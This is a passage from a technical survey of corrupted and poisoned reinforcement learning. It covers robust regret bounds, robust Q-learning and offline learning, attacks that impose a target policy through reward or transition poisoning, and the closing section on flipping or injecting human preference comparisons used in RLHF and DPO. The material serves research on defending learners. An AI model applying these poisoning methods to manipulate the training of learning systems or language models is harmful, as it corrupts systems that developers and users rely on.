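A learner that sees all transitions after each episode can work out where each of the A^(HS) policies would have led and score them all. Its regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but scoring that many takes an enormous amount of computing. As Schlisselberg and colleagues recount, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that sublinear regret against adversarial transitions is computationally hard to achieve, even when the learner sees all transitions afterwards.

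### When only a few steps are vulnerable

Schlisselberg and colleagues also study an adversary that controls the transitions at only Λ of the H steps, the same ones in every episode. On the news site, these might be pages hosted by a hacked partner. A corruption budget is a poor way to describe this case. If one step per session is fully corrupted, C grows in proportion to T, so a bound of order C is useless.

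Their learner keeps track of what happened at the vulnerable steps. Let a *condition* c list the state, action and next state at each vulnerable step so far. For a fixed policy, let μ(s, a, c) be the chance of reaching s by way of c and taking action a, provided that the adversary's transitions go as c describes. This chance depends only on steps that the adversary doesn't control, so it is the same in every episode. Let ϱₜ(c) be the probability that the adversary's transitions do go that way in episode t. Then

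qₜ(s, a) = Σ_c μ(s, a, c) · ϱₜ(c)

The learner can fold the changing factor ϱₜ(c) into the rewards, which turns the problem of adversarial transitions into one of adversarial rewards.

The main term of the regret bound is H·√(T·S^(2Λ+1)·A^(Λ+1)), which is exponential in Λ but not in H. With two actions and 20 steps, the factor A^(Λ+1) is 8 when two steps are vulnerable, compared with about a million when every step is. With ten states and two vulnerable steps, the factor S^(2Λ+1) is still 100,000. The bound compares the learner with policies that may use the whole history of an episode, because the best policy may need that history when transitions are adversarial. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive and the learner is compared only with policies that ignore history, S³ replaces S^(2Λ+1), but the algorithm is slow. Both algorithms require the vulnerable steps to be known in advance. For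 the case where they are unknown, Schlisselberg and colleagues prove regret of order T^(2/3), which they doubt is the best possible.

### From C·√T to √T + C

The other way to make the problem learnable is to limit the total corruption. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee under this kind of limit for a learner that sees only its own path. It measures the total corruption, C, as the number of corrupted episodes.

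Neither of two standard approaches worked for Lykouris and colleagues. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are *optimistic*, meaning that they follow the policy that could have the highest value given the data so far. They explore mainly in the early episodes, so an adversary who corrupts those can do lasting damage. Elimination algorithms that choose at random among the surviving actions do well in corrupted bandit problems, but Lykouris and colleagues show that the regret of such algorithms can be exponential in H in this setting. In a lock with fixed labels, two actions and 20 steps, random choices find the full sequence about once in a million episodes. Their algorithm instead combines optimism with elimination in a version of the layered race described earlier, where each layer also uses estimates from the pooled data. Its worst-case regret is of order C·√T + C², ignoring the dependence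 on S, A and H.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the product of C and √T by treating every policy as an arm in BARBAR. They measure the size of the corruption separately for rewards (C_R) and transitions (C_P). Against a weak adversary the regret is of order

√T + (1 + C_P)·(C_P + C_R)

If the adversary doesn't corrupt the transitions, corruption adds only C_R, so the square comes from corrupted transitions. The algorithm is impractical because it has to evaluate so many policies, 2¹⁰⁰ of them with just ten states, two actions and ten steps.

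Wei and colleagues achieved regret of √T + C with an efficient algorithm that doesn't need to be given C. This matches a lower bound that Tianhao Wu and colleagues proved in 2021. The table shows the difference for a million episodes, again leaving out S, A, H and constants. An episode earns at most 1 on this scale, so a regret bound above a million guarantees nothing.

| Source | Regret | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
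|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | C·√T + C² | 110,000 | 2,000,000 | 110,000,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 11,000 | 1,001,000 | 100,001,000 |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, since the first counts corrupted episodes and the others add up sizes.

### Competing guesses about C

The method of Wei and colleagues is the general conversion for unknown budgets mentioned earlier, and it also works for bandits. It starts from an algorithm that needs to know C and runs as follows:

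1. Start several copies of the algorithm. Copy i assumes that C is at most 2^i, and the smallest assumption, 2^k, is about √T.
2. In each episode, pick one copy at random. The copy with the smallest assumption runs about half of the time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on.
3. Divide each copy's total reward by its probability of running, to estimate what it would have earned over all the episodes.
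4. If a copy trails one with a larger assumption by more than its guaranteed regret and chance can explain, discard the copy with the smallest assumption and restart with k + 1.

Suppose T is a million, the true C is 5,000, and the copies assume 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and up. As in the layered race, random selection means that less corruption reaches the copies that seldom run. The copy that assumes 8,192 receives only about a sixteenth of the corruption, or about 310 units, so it needs margins for 8,192/16 = 512 units. The same calculation gives 512 for every other copy. The copy that assumes 1,024 receives about 2,500 units and may settle on a bad policy. Suppose it earns 200,000 in its half of the episodes, while the copy that assumes 8,192 earns 37,500 in its sixteenth. Scaled up to all the episodes, the totals are 400,000 and 600,000. If the difference is more than the guarantee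 allows, C must be above 1,024.

A copy with a wrong assumption may also keep earning as much reward as the others. The test then leaves it running, which does no harm.

The learner loses some reward before the test detects a failing copy. The smallest correct assumption is roughly C, and the copy that makes it runs with probability roughly 2^k/C. The random error in its scaled total is therefore on the order of √(T·C/2^k). Since 2^k is at least about √T, this error is at most about √(C·√T), the geometric mean of C and √T, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The number of restarts grows only logarithmically with T.

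The constants in the proof are large. For ten-step sessions and 99% confidence, the test's margin of error for the copy assuming 8,192 exceeds a million, so the comparison in the example couldn't trigger a restart within a million sessions. Wei and colleagues also give a version for problems in which one policy beats all others by at least Δ. Its regret is of order 1/Δ + C when 1/Δ is smaller than √T.

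### Large state spaces and learned models

These bounds grow with the number of states, and a real site has far too many to list. In a *linear* Markov decision process, d features describe each state and action, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features. Wei and colleagues apply the same scheme to this case, but their efficient algorithm has regret of order √T + C_r, where

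C_r = √(T · Σₜ cₜ²)

C_r equals C when the adversary spreads its corruption evenly and is larger when the adversary concentrates it. If 100 episodes in a million each have corruption of size 1, C is 100 and C_r is 10,000. They reach a bound of √T + C only with an algorithm that is too slow to run. They also prove a bound of √T + C_r for a much broader family of value functions, which need not be linear, but that algorithm is slow too. Weighting uncertain records, as described in the previous section, later improved the dependence on corruption. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2023 work extended this weighting to general value functions, with a corruption term that matches the lower bound.

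The algorithms above for large state spaces estimate values directly. Ye and colleagues study learners that instead fit a model of the transition probabilities and plan with it. Their algorithm fits the model by maximum likelihood, giving less weight to records on which the candidate models disagree strongly. Among the models that still fit, it then plans with the one that predicts the highest reward. Its regret is of order √T plus a corruption term, which is C multiplied by H and by a measure of how complex the set of candidate models is. They prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order H·d·C on linear problems.

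This guarantee makes the restrictive assumptions that the learner knows the rewards and that the adversary can't cause a transition that never happens in the clean environment. It also measures corruption by the relative change in a transition's probability. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% counts as one unit of corruption, while raising it from 50% to 51% counts as only about 0.02. The guarantee is therefore weakest against an adversary who makes rare events common.

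### Q-learning with false records

*Q-learning* keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each for the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It has no fixed episodes, and with a discount factor of γ it in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

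One huge false reward can ruin an entry, and later updates pass the error on to every state that leads there.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, assume Huber contamination of the rewards at rate η, with no limit on the size of a false reward. Their algorithm stores all the recorded rewards for each state and action and replaces the latest reward in the update with a *trimmed mean*. Half of the records set a lower and an upper cut-off, and the algorithm averages the records in the other half that lie between them. This occasionally fails, so the algorithm also rejects any average that is implausibly large. The largest error in the table shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as in ordinary Q-learning, until it reaches a floor of order

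σ·√η / (λ·(1 − γ))

Here σ bounds the standard deviation of the clean rewards, and λ is the share of steps the learner spends on the least-visited state-action pair.

More data can't remove this kind of error floor. Suppose a page either never leads to a purchase or leads one reader in 99 to spend $100. In the first case, the adversary fakes a $100 purchase on 1% of steps. In the second, it records no purchase on 1% of steps. Both cases then produce records with a $100 purchase on exactly 1% of steps, so the learner can't tell them apart. The true averages differ by about $1. This equals σ√η, since spending in the second case has a standard deviation σ of about $10 and the corruption rate η is 1%. If the reader returns to the page at every step and γ is 0.9, the total future rewards differ by about $10, so the learner's estimate is at least $5 off in one of the two cases. Maity and Mitra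 prove a general lower bound of order σ√η/(1 − γ).

The example relies on rare, large rewards. When clean rewards have a known range, as clicks do, the adversary can shift an average by only about η times that range. If the clean reward for a given state and action never varies and η is below one half, the learner can recover that reward exactly by taking the median of the records.

The lower bound doesn't contain λ, while the algorithm's floor does, and if the rarest combination accounts for 0.1% of steps this makes a difference of a factor of 1,000. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, closed the gap and also let the adversary falsify the recorded next state. The new algorithm divides the run into about 2·log T/(1 − γ) batches, or 276 for a million steps at γ = 0.9, and leaves the table unchanged within each batch. At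 the end of a batch, it takes a robust average of the rewards and another of the look-ahead values maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), and makes a single update. The look-ahead values have a known range, so false next states shift their average by order η instead of √η. The floor is now on the order of the larger of two terms:

σ·√η/(1 − γ) for false rewards

σ·η/(1 − γ)² for false next states

The second term also requires σ to bound the average rewards. With σ = 1 and η = 1%, both terms are 1 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the first term is 10 and the second is 100. No true value can exceed 100 at that γ, so the guarantee gives no information. False next states therefore matter most when the learner gives distant rewards a lot of weight. However, the lower bound covers only false rewards, and a better algorithm might reduce the second term.

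In a simulation with 100 states, Maity and Mitra replaced rewards with −1,000,000 on as few as 0.1% of steps and also falsified next states. Ordinary Q-learning was highly vulnerable, while the batch version settled near the correct values. But the discount factor γ was only 0.5, so errors hardly built up.

The factor λ disappears because this adversary chooses what to record but not which steps to corrupt, so every combination of state and action has about the same share of false records. An adversary who could choose the steps, with η = 1%, could corrupt every record of a combination that accounts for 0.1% of steps. The analysis also assumes that the state at each step is drawn independently. In one continuous run, a learner that sees its current state correctly could detect a false next state by comparing it with its actual state one step later.

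### Learning from a fixed log

An *offline* learner receives a log of past behaviour and must choose a policy without gathering new evidence. Suppose only 1% of the sessions in the news site's log include lurid headlines. An adversary who corrupts 0.1% of all sessions can then falsify a tenth of the evidence about lurid headlines. An online learner could check by showing more of them, but an offline learner can't, and a longer log with the same proportions would have the same problem.

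Ye and colleagues prove a floor of this form. With T logged episodes and total corruption C, no learner can guarantee a loss per episode below the order of

C / (T · coverage)

where coverage measures how well the log can tell the candidate models apart. Their offline algorithm comes within a factor of about H of this floor if the log covers all the options reasonably well. C/T is the average corruption per episode, so the floor stays where it is if the adversary corrupts a fixed share of a growing log.

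Few real logs cover every option. *Single-policy concentrability* is a weaker condition that only requires the log to cover the situations the best policy would meet. A learner can then be *pessimistic*, judging each policy by the lowest value consistent with the log, which steers it away from options with little evidence. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting under a form of nasty noise that corrupts a fraction η of the N logged episodes. Let κ measure how poorly the log covers the best policy's situations, with κ = 1 if the best policy produced the log. For linear problems with d features, the paper cites a 2021 bound by Zhang and colleagues of order H³·√(dκη), which holds only when N is much larger than d.

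Tran and colleagues study the case where there are more features than episodes, but only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner doesn't know which. They prove a loss of order H³·√(sκη) once the log is long enough. The required length grows with s but only logarithmically with d. If only ten of 10,000 features matter, this lowers the floor by a factor of about 32.

The usual form of pessimism fails here. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the value of every action in every state before choosing a policy. Since the relevant features are unknown, each penalty has to allow for the worst possible set of them, and the penalties become so large that the guarantee is useless. Tran and colleagues instead use an *actor–critic* method, which fixes a policy, evaluates it and then improves it. The evaluation only has to avoid overestimating that one policy's value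 at the start of an episode, so it can be much less pessimistic.

The bound of H³·√(sκη) relies on a regression method that is too slow for large problems. With a faster method, the bound grows with η^(1/4) instead of √η, and the evaluation step still has no known fast algorithm. The factor H³ also weakens both bounds. For ten-step episodes with s = 10 and κ = 1, and ignoring constants, the √η bound is below the largest possible loss only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one episode in 100,000, and the η^(1/4) bound only if it corrupts fewer than one in ten billion.

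The voting method described earlier for labels can also certify choices made from a log. The learner trains a policy on each part of the log and has the policies vote on the action in every state. If a state has a clear majority, rewriting a limited number of episodes can't change the choice in that state. To certify the reward of a whole session, the learner would also have to trace every path that could follow an uncertified choice, because one changed headline may lead to states where the vote is closer.

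## When can an attacker impose a policy of its choice?

An attacker can hijack a bandit learner by lowering the rewards of every action except the one it wants. In a Markov decision process, the attacker usually wants to impose a target policy, which specifies an action in each state, and a single false reward or transition can change the value of many policies. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) treats the attack as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest change to the environment that makes the target policy the best one. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the clean rewards and transitions but not the learner's algorithm.

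Suppose a news site's readers are either satisfied or annoyed. Satisfied readers click on a plain headline 50% of the time and on a lurid one 60% of the time, but the plain headline annoys one in eight of them and the lurid one annoys half. Annoyed readers always get the home page, click on something there 10% of the time, and become satisfied again half the time. If the site shows satisfied readers plain headlines, 80% of its page views go to satisfied readers and it gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 clicks per page. The attacker wants the site to show them lurid headlines instead, which would reduce the share of page views going to satisfied readers to half and clicks per page to 0.35.

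Write ρ(π) for the average reward per step under policy π, and μ^π(s) for the share of steps that the policy spends in state s. A hat marks a quantity in the poisoned environment. The attacker needs

ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every policy π other than the target π†

where the margin ε > 0 ensures that the target wins clearly. With ten states and four actions, this is about a million conditions.

### Why one-state changes are enough

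Rakhsha and colleagues reduce the million conditions to 30. They call a policy a *neighbour* of the target if it differs from the target in exactly one state, and prove that if the target beats every neighbour by ε, it beats every other policy by ε.

To see why, we can start with a policy that differs from the target in several states. If the target beats all its neighbours, it is the only optimal policy, and a standard result on policy improvement implies that in at least one of those states, switching back to the target's action raises the score. Repeating this until only one state differs gives a neighbour that scores at least as well as the original policy, and the target beats that neighbour by ε. The argument assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, just as both kinds of reader keep coming to the site.

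If the attacker changes only rewards, the shares μ stay fixed and each condition is linear in the new rewards. Standard software then finds the best attack quickly, in under a second for a chain of 100 states. A solution always exists as long as rewards have no upper or lower limit. Its size depends on how far the target trails its neighbours. For each state s and each action a that the target doesn't take there, let

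χ(s, a) = max{0, [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ(s)}

where the neighbour plays a in s, and μ(s) is the share of steps it spends there. Lowering each reward r(s, a) by χ(s, a) is enough to make the target best. The largest single change in the best attack therefore lies between

(α/2) · max χ and max χ

where α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state–action pairs.

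For the news site with ε = 0.01, the only neighbour is the policy of plain headlines, and χ = (0.42 − 0.35 + 0.01)/0.8 = 0.1. The attacker can succeed by lowering the click rate of plain headlines from 0.5 to 0.4. The overlap α is 0.625, so the bounds are 0.03 and 0.1. The best attack needs changes of only 0.05 because it also raises the recorded click rates of lurid headlines and the home page.

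### Planning agents and online learners

The better of these two attacks depends on when the agent encounters the poisoned environment. A *planning agent* receives a complete description of the environment, such as a simulator, and computes the best policy from it. The attacker changes the description once, so its best strategy is to keep the changes small, whichever parts of the description they affect.

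An *online learner* receives one reward and one next state at a time, and each one the attacker alters adds to the total amount of change. Once the site has settled on lurid headlines, the attack with changes of 0.05 still alters the reward by 0.05 clicks per page, or 50,000 clicks over a million pages. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore require online attacks to leave the rewards and transitions of the target's own actions unchanged, just as the oracle attack on bandits does with the target's rewards.

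As in that attack, the learner's own efficiency then limits the cost. If the learner's expected regret in the poisoned environment is at most R, it departs from the target on average at most about

(μ_max/ε) · R

times, where μ_max is the largest value of μ(s) in the formula for χ. For the news site, this is 80R showings of plain headlines, each with 0.1 hidden clicks on average, for a total of 8R. A larger margin can again be cheaper. With ε = 0.09, the total is at most about 1.8R.

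In simulations with four states, the attacker's average cost per step kept falling against UCRL, an optimistic algorithm with sublinear regret. The cost levelled off against Q-learning with a fixed rate of random exploration, because the learner never stopped trying other actions.

### Poisoning the transitions

An attacker may find it easier to change the state an action leads to than the reward it brings. On the news site, it could attach pop-ups to plain headlines. If these raise the chance that a plain headline annoys a content reader from one in eight to one in three, the policy of plain headlines gets only 0.34 clicks per page, 0.01 fewer than the lurid policy, even though every click is genuine.

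Unlike reward poisoning, an attack on transitions alone can be impossible. If every page earned the same number of clicks whatever the reader's mood, no change in the transitions would make one policy better than another. Even on the example site, an attacker who doesn't change the target's own transitions can't achieve a margin above about 0.117, which is reached when every plain headline annoys its reader. Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success, which is roughly that sending the learner to the worst state after a rival action makes up for any immediate advantage of that action. For the news site, this condition gives the same limit of 0.117. In their four-state simulation, attacks on transitions alone failed for margins above 0.85.

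The longer version of this work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), lets the attacker change both and extends the analysis to discounted rewards. To make a rival action less attractive, the attacker can move some of its probability from a valuable next state to the worst one. This is more efficient than lowering the reward when

γ · C_r · (V_high − V_low) > 2 · C_p

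where C_r and C_p are the costs of one unit of change in rewards and in probabilities, V_high and V_low are the values of the two states, and γ is the discount factor (1 for average rewards). The factor 2 appears because moving probability lowers one entry and raises another. In the example, the two states differ in value by 0.5, so pop-ups are the better tool only if a unit of reward costs more than four times as much to change as a unit of probability. In simulations, attacks on both could be much cheaper than attacks on either alone.

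### Limits on each reward

Reward poisoning is guaranteed to work only when rewards are unbounded. Suppose nobody ever clicks on the pages that the target policy shows. The attacker can hide all the clicks on other pages, but this only produces a tie, since a page can't get fewer than zero clicks. To break the tie, the attacker has to keep adding fake clicks to the target. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that when rewards are bounded, neither changing rewards alone nor changing the learner's actions alone can guarantee success. An attacker who does both can impose any target policy on any learner whose regret grows at the best possible rate. This takes total manipulation of order √T and no advance knowledge of the environment. With unbounded rewards, changing rewards alone is enough, and the total manipulation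 is of the same order.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit each alteration to a size b and leave the total unlimited. Their learner uses Q-learning with discount factor γ. Altering every reward by b changes the total discounted reward by at most b/(1 − γ), and they prove that the learner's estimates eventually stay within this distance of the true values. To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker must therefore close a gap in value of at most 2b/(1 − γ). This gives three thresholds:

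- Below b₁ = (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the learner ends up with the optimal policy despite the attack.
- Below b₂ = (1 − γ)/2 times G, where G is the most value that the target's action gives up in any state, the attacker can't hold the learner to the target policy.
- Above b₃ = (1 + γ)/2 times G, the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a finite number of steps.

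The attack behind b₃ raises the value of each target action by b/(1 + γ) and lowers the value of every other action by the same amount. This requires changing each reward by at most b, and it makes the target action the best one in any state where its value was less than 2b/(1 + γ) below the highest.

If G = 1 and γ = 0.9, the attack fails when b is below 0.05 and succeeds when b is above 0.95. The theorems don't determine what happens between these values, and the ratio of the two thresholds, b₃/b₂, grows from 19 to 199 when γ rises to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues infer that designers can make a learner harder to poison by choosing rewards that clearly separate good actions from bad ones. This helps only if the attacker's limit b doesn't grow with the rewards.

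A feasible attack can still be slow. Zhang and colleagues use a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wants a learner at the left-hand end to keep walking into the wall. If the poisoned rewards are fixed in advance and favour moving left, the learner may reach the states on the right only through a long run of random steps. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

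An *adaptive* attacker, who watches the learner's table of values and adjusts the rewards during learning, can be much faster. It first lures the learner to the most distant target state (a state where the attacker wants a particular action), teaches that action, and then moves to the next most distant one. The attack takes time polynomial in the number of states if there are few target states and the limit on each alteration is too high to matter. The bound on this time contains a factor of (A/e)^k for A actions, an exploration rate of e and k target states. With two actions and 10% exploration, this factor is 20 for one target state and 8,000 for three.

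### When the features protect the learner

These results treat every state and action separately. If actions share features, as in a linear Markov decision process, a false reward for one action also changes the learner's estimates for others, which can make some target policies unreachable. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this. Under its definition, an environment is *attackable* for a given target policy if, for every learner with sublinear regret, some attack makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, the environment is *intrinsically robust*.

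Let φ(s, a) be the feature vector of an action and θ_h the clean reward weights at step h, so that the clean reward is ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩. The test looks for poisoned weights θ†_h that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε
2. ⟨φ(s, π†(s)), θ†_h⟩ = ⟨φ(s, π†(s)), θ_h⟩
3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

Here Q† is the total future reward under the poisoned weights if the learner takes the given action and then follows the target policy. Line 1 requires the target's action to be better than every other action by at least ε, at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. Line 2 ensures that the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target, as in the online attacks of Rakhsha and colleagues. Line 3 keeps the weights within the range that the theory of linear Markov decision processes normally assumes. Line 3 is quadratic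 in the weights and the other two constraints are linear, so this is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle well.

If the largest possible ε is positive, the attacker can impose the target policy by replacing the reward with the one that the poisoned weights give whenever the learner departs from the target. The learner's sublinear regret again limits the total corruption. If the largest ε is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the environment is robust.

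A one-step example shows how features can block an attack. Suppose an article about sport has features (1, 0), one about politics has (0, 1), and one that mixes the two equally has (0.5, 0.5). Their clean click rates are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and the attacker wants the site to show the mixed article. Under any weights (x, y), the mixed article's reward is (x + y)/2, the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed both. At best, the attacker can make all three rewards equal, for example by setting x = y = 0.5. The largest margin is therefore zero, and the environment counts as robust under the test.

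The attacker could still ignore the linear model and hide every click on the other two articles, but it would have to keep hiding clicks for as long as the site runs. No linear model fits the resulting records. From thousands of showings of the mixed article, the learner can estimate that x + y is about 1, but not how x and y differ. Its estimates for the three articles stay roughly equal, so an optimistic learner keeps returning to the two pure articles, where its uncertainty is greater.

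If each article instead has its own feature, the vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The attacker can set the first two weights to 0 and leave the third at 0.5. The mixed article then wins by 0.5 and the attack succeeds. The two cases differ only in how the learner describes the articles and readers. The cruder description protects the site from this attack, but it would also prevent the site from learning that a mixed article really was the most popular.

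The proof of robustness covers only one learner, an optimistic least-squares algorithm called LSVI-UCB, so another learner with sublinear regret might still be vulnerable in the same environment. The proof also uses much stronger regularisation than the original algorithm, which raises the regret bound to order T^(3/4). As with bandits, a learner that explores more is harder for an attacker to control.

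Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also state that their test reproduces Zhang and colleagues' threshold b₃ if a limit on the size of each alteration replaces the third constraint. This seems to require dropping the second constraint as well, because the attack behind b₃ raises the target's own rewards. For example, in a one-step choice between options with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, where the target is the 0.5 option, b₃ is 0.05. An attacker who can't change the target's rewards has to lower the other option's rate by more than 0.1.

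### Testing the prediction

Few realistic environments are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that make an environment approximately linear, and applied the test to those features. They used three simulated control tasks (a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum) and a small grid world. For each environment, they collected 100 learned representations that the test classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust, then attacked learners for up to 20,000 episodes. The learner ended up with the attacker's chosen behaviour, such as running backwards, in 97% to 100% of the attackable cases. The attack failed in 88% to 93% of the robust cases.

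These figures reflect the learned features more than the tasks. The network's training is random, and the same task was attackable in some runs and robust in others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues repeated the training, sometimes stopping it early, until they had enough attackable and robust cases. An operator who finds that one representation of a robot task is robust therefore can't conclude that the task is safe. A failed attack doesn't show that the task is safe either, because a better attack might succeed.

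The test can also be fragile. On artificial linear problems, moderate noise in the reward weights hardly affected the clear cases. But when the largest margin was within 0.1 of zero, the heaviest noise changed 40% of the classifications. Even small errors in the features could reverse many classifications, and real applications have to estimate those features.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment can estimate what it needs while attacking. The paper bounds the total cost of such an attack by order T^(3/4) under several further assumptions, including that the learner is of a particular type. The procedure may fail to find an attack even if one exists.

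### Poisoning through another agent

Some attackers can't change the rewards or the transitions but control another agent in the same environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who changes the behaviour of the victim's partner during training. The victim learns the best response to this behaviour, and the attacker wants that response to be the target policy. The attacker also tries to minimise the distance between the partner's new behaviour and its usual behaviour.

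The simplest example has one step. The partner plays a or b. The victim gets 1 for matching the partner's action, 0 for a mismatch and r for sitting out, where r is between 0 and 1. The partner normally plays a, so the victim does too. To make the victim sit out, the attacker has to make the partner unpredictable. The best it can do is make the partner play a and b with equal probability, which lowers the victim's average reward for trying to match to 0.5. The attack therefore works only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. An attacker who could alter rewards could just raise r to 1 + ε.

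With many states, even deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard. The partner's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state, and the attacker's conditions multiply these two effects. The problem becomes easy again if the partner can't influence the transitions and the victim keeps visiting every state whatever the partner does. Mohammadi and colleagues use this in a search method that treats the visit frequencies as fixed, solves the easier problem, moves the partner's behaviour slightly towards the solution, and recalculates the frequencies.

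In one experiment, the victim managed a warehouse's stock and the attacker controlled customer demand. The attacker wanted the victim to restock to seven items whenever it had fewer. The search found attacks that needed less manipulation than those found by simpler methods, but versions of the search that took large steps often failed to find any attack. The attack became harder when the partner followed the attacker's policy only part of the time.

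### Planning in an environment that may be poisoned

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves a clue, because the rival policies whose scores it had to lower end up exactly ε below the target policy. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses this clue to defend an agent that plans with rewards that may be poisoned.

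In the example of the two articles, the click rates are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. An attacker who wants B to lead by 0.05, and minimises the sum of the squared changes, moves each rate by 0.075, so the site's operator sees 0.525 for A and 0.575 for B. If the operator knows that the attacker uses a margin of 0.05, a lead of exactly that size is suspicious. The clean rates could be 0.525 + x and 0.575 − x for any x ≥ 0 that keeps both rates valid. Showing only B could therefore result in a low click rate. Tossing a coin for each visitor gives an expected click rate of 0.55 whatever x is, which is more than any other mix of the two articles can guarantee.

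The general theorem guarantees that, in Markov decision processes, the defender's policy earns at least as much in the clean environment as it appears to earn in the poisoned one. The guarantee holds as long as the defender's guess of the attacker's margin is at least as large as the true margin. If the operator assumed a margin of 0.03, B's lead of 0.05 would look genuine and the site would show B to everyone.

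## How is corrupted human preference feedback modelled?

Developers of language models usually have no numerical reward for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect many of these comparisons, estimate a reward from them and train a policy on that reward. The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt and the action is a whole answer. An attacker who falsifies comparisons can therefore change the reward used to train the model.

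Suppose a news site trains a model to summarise articles, and asks readers to choose between pairs of summaries. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, gives each summary a reward r and assumes that

P(a reader prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A's reward is higher than B's by 1, readers prefer A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they prefer A 88% of the time. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the estimated difference in reward is log(p/(1 − p)).

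Once developers have fitted a reward model to the comparisons, they train the policy π to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model π_ref. A constant β sets the penalty for moving away. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(A)·e^(r(A)/β), so with β = 0.5, a lead of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this formula in reverse:

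r(A) − r(B) = β·log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β·log[π(B)/π_ref(B)]

It puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

### What one flipped comparison can do

An attacker can give a numerical reward a false value of any size, but can only flip the label of a comparison, because the label has just two possible values. The number of corrupted rounds therefore equals the total size of the corruption, as it does with clicks. Di, He and Gu (2024) point this out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* for a *dueling bandit*, a learner that picks two actions in each round and sees only which one wins.

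The effect of a flip on the estimated reward still depends on the number of comparisons, and flips do the most harm where there are few. If A and B have each won five of ten comparisons, one flip moves the estimated lead from 0 to 0.41. If each has won 500 of 1,000, one flip moves the lead by only 0.004.

Flipped comparisons also do more harm when one option wins nearly all the time. If A has won 990 of 1,000 comparisons, its estimated lead is 4.6, and flipping ten of its wins lowers this to 3.9. Ten flips in an even contest would move the estimate by only 0.04. This is because σ is nearly flat at large leads, so a small change in the share of wins corresponds to a large change in reward.

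Both effects appear in the bound that Di and colleagues prove. Their adversary sees the chosen pair and the true preference before deciding whether to flip it, and may flip at most C labels. If rewards are linear in d features, regret is on the order of

(d√T + dC)/κ

where κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible leads. The slope is 0.25 in an even contest and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it is uncertain, as in linear bandits, and the bound is nearly the best possible. For the logistic curve σ, Di and colleagues also give an algorithm that removes κ from the first term, but the corruption term still contains it.

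### Flipping old comparisons or adding new ones

Most language-model developers train on a fixed set of comparisons. An attacker who controls some annotators can flip labels in this set, while one who contributes data can add new comparisons and choose the answers in them. The theory of both attacks mostly assumes linear rewards or, for DPO, *log-linear* policies, in which an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features.

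Under these assumptions, each comparison pulls the fitted weights towards agreement with its label, with a strength proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. Training ends where these pulls balance.

Suppose readers have compared summaries A and B 1,000 times and A has won 730. An attacker wants the model to put B ahead by the same margin. At that target, the model gives a vote for A a probability of 27%, so each of the 730 votes for A pulls with strength 0.73. Each of the 270 votes for B pulls the other way with strength 0.27. The net pull towards A is

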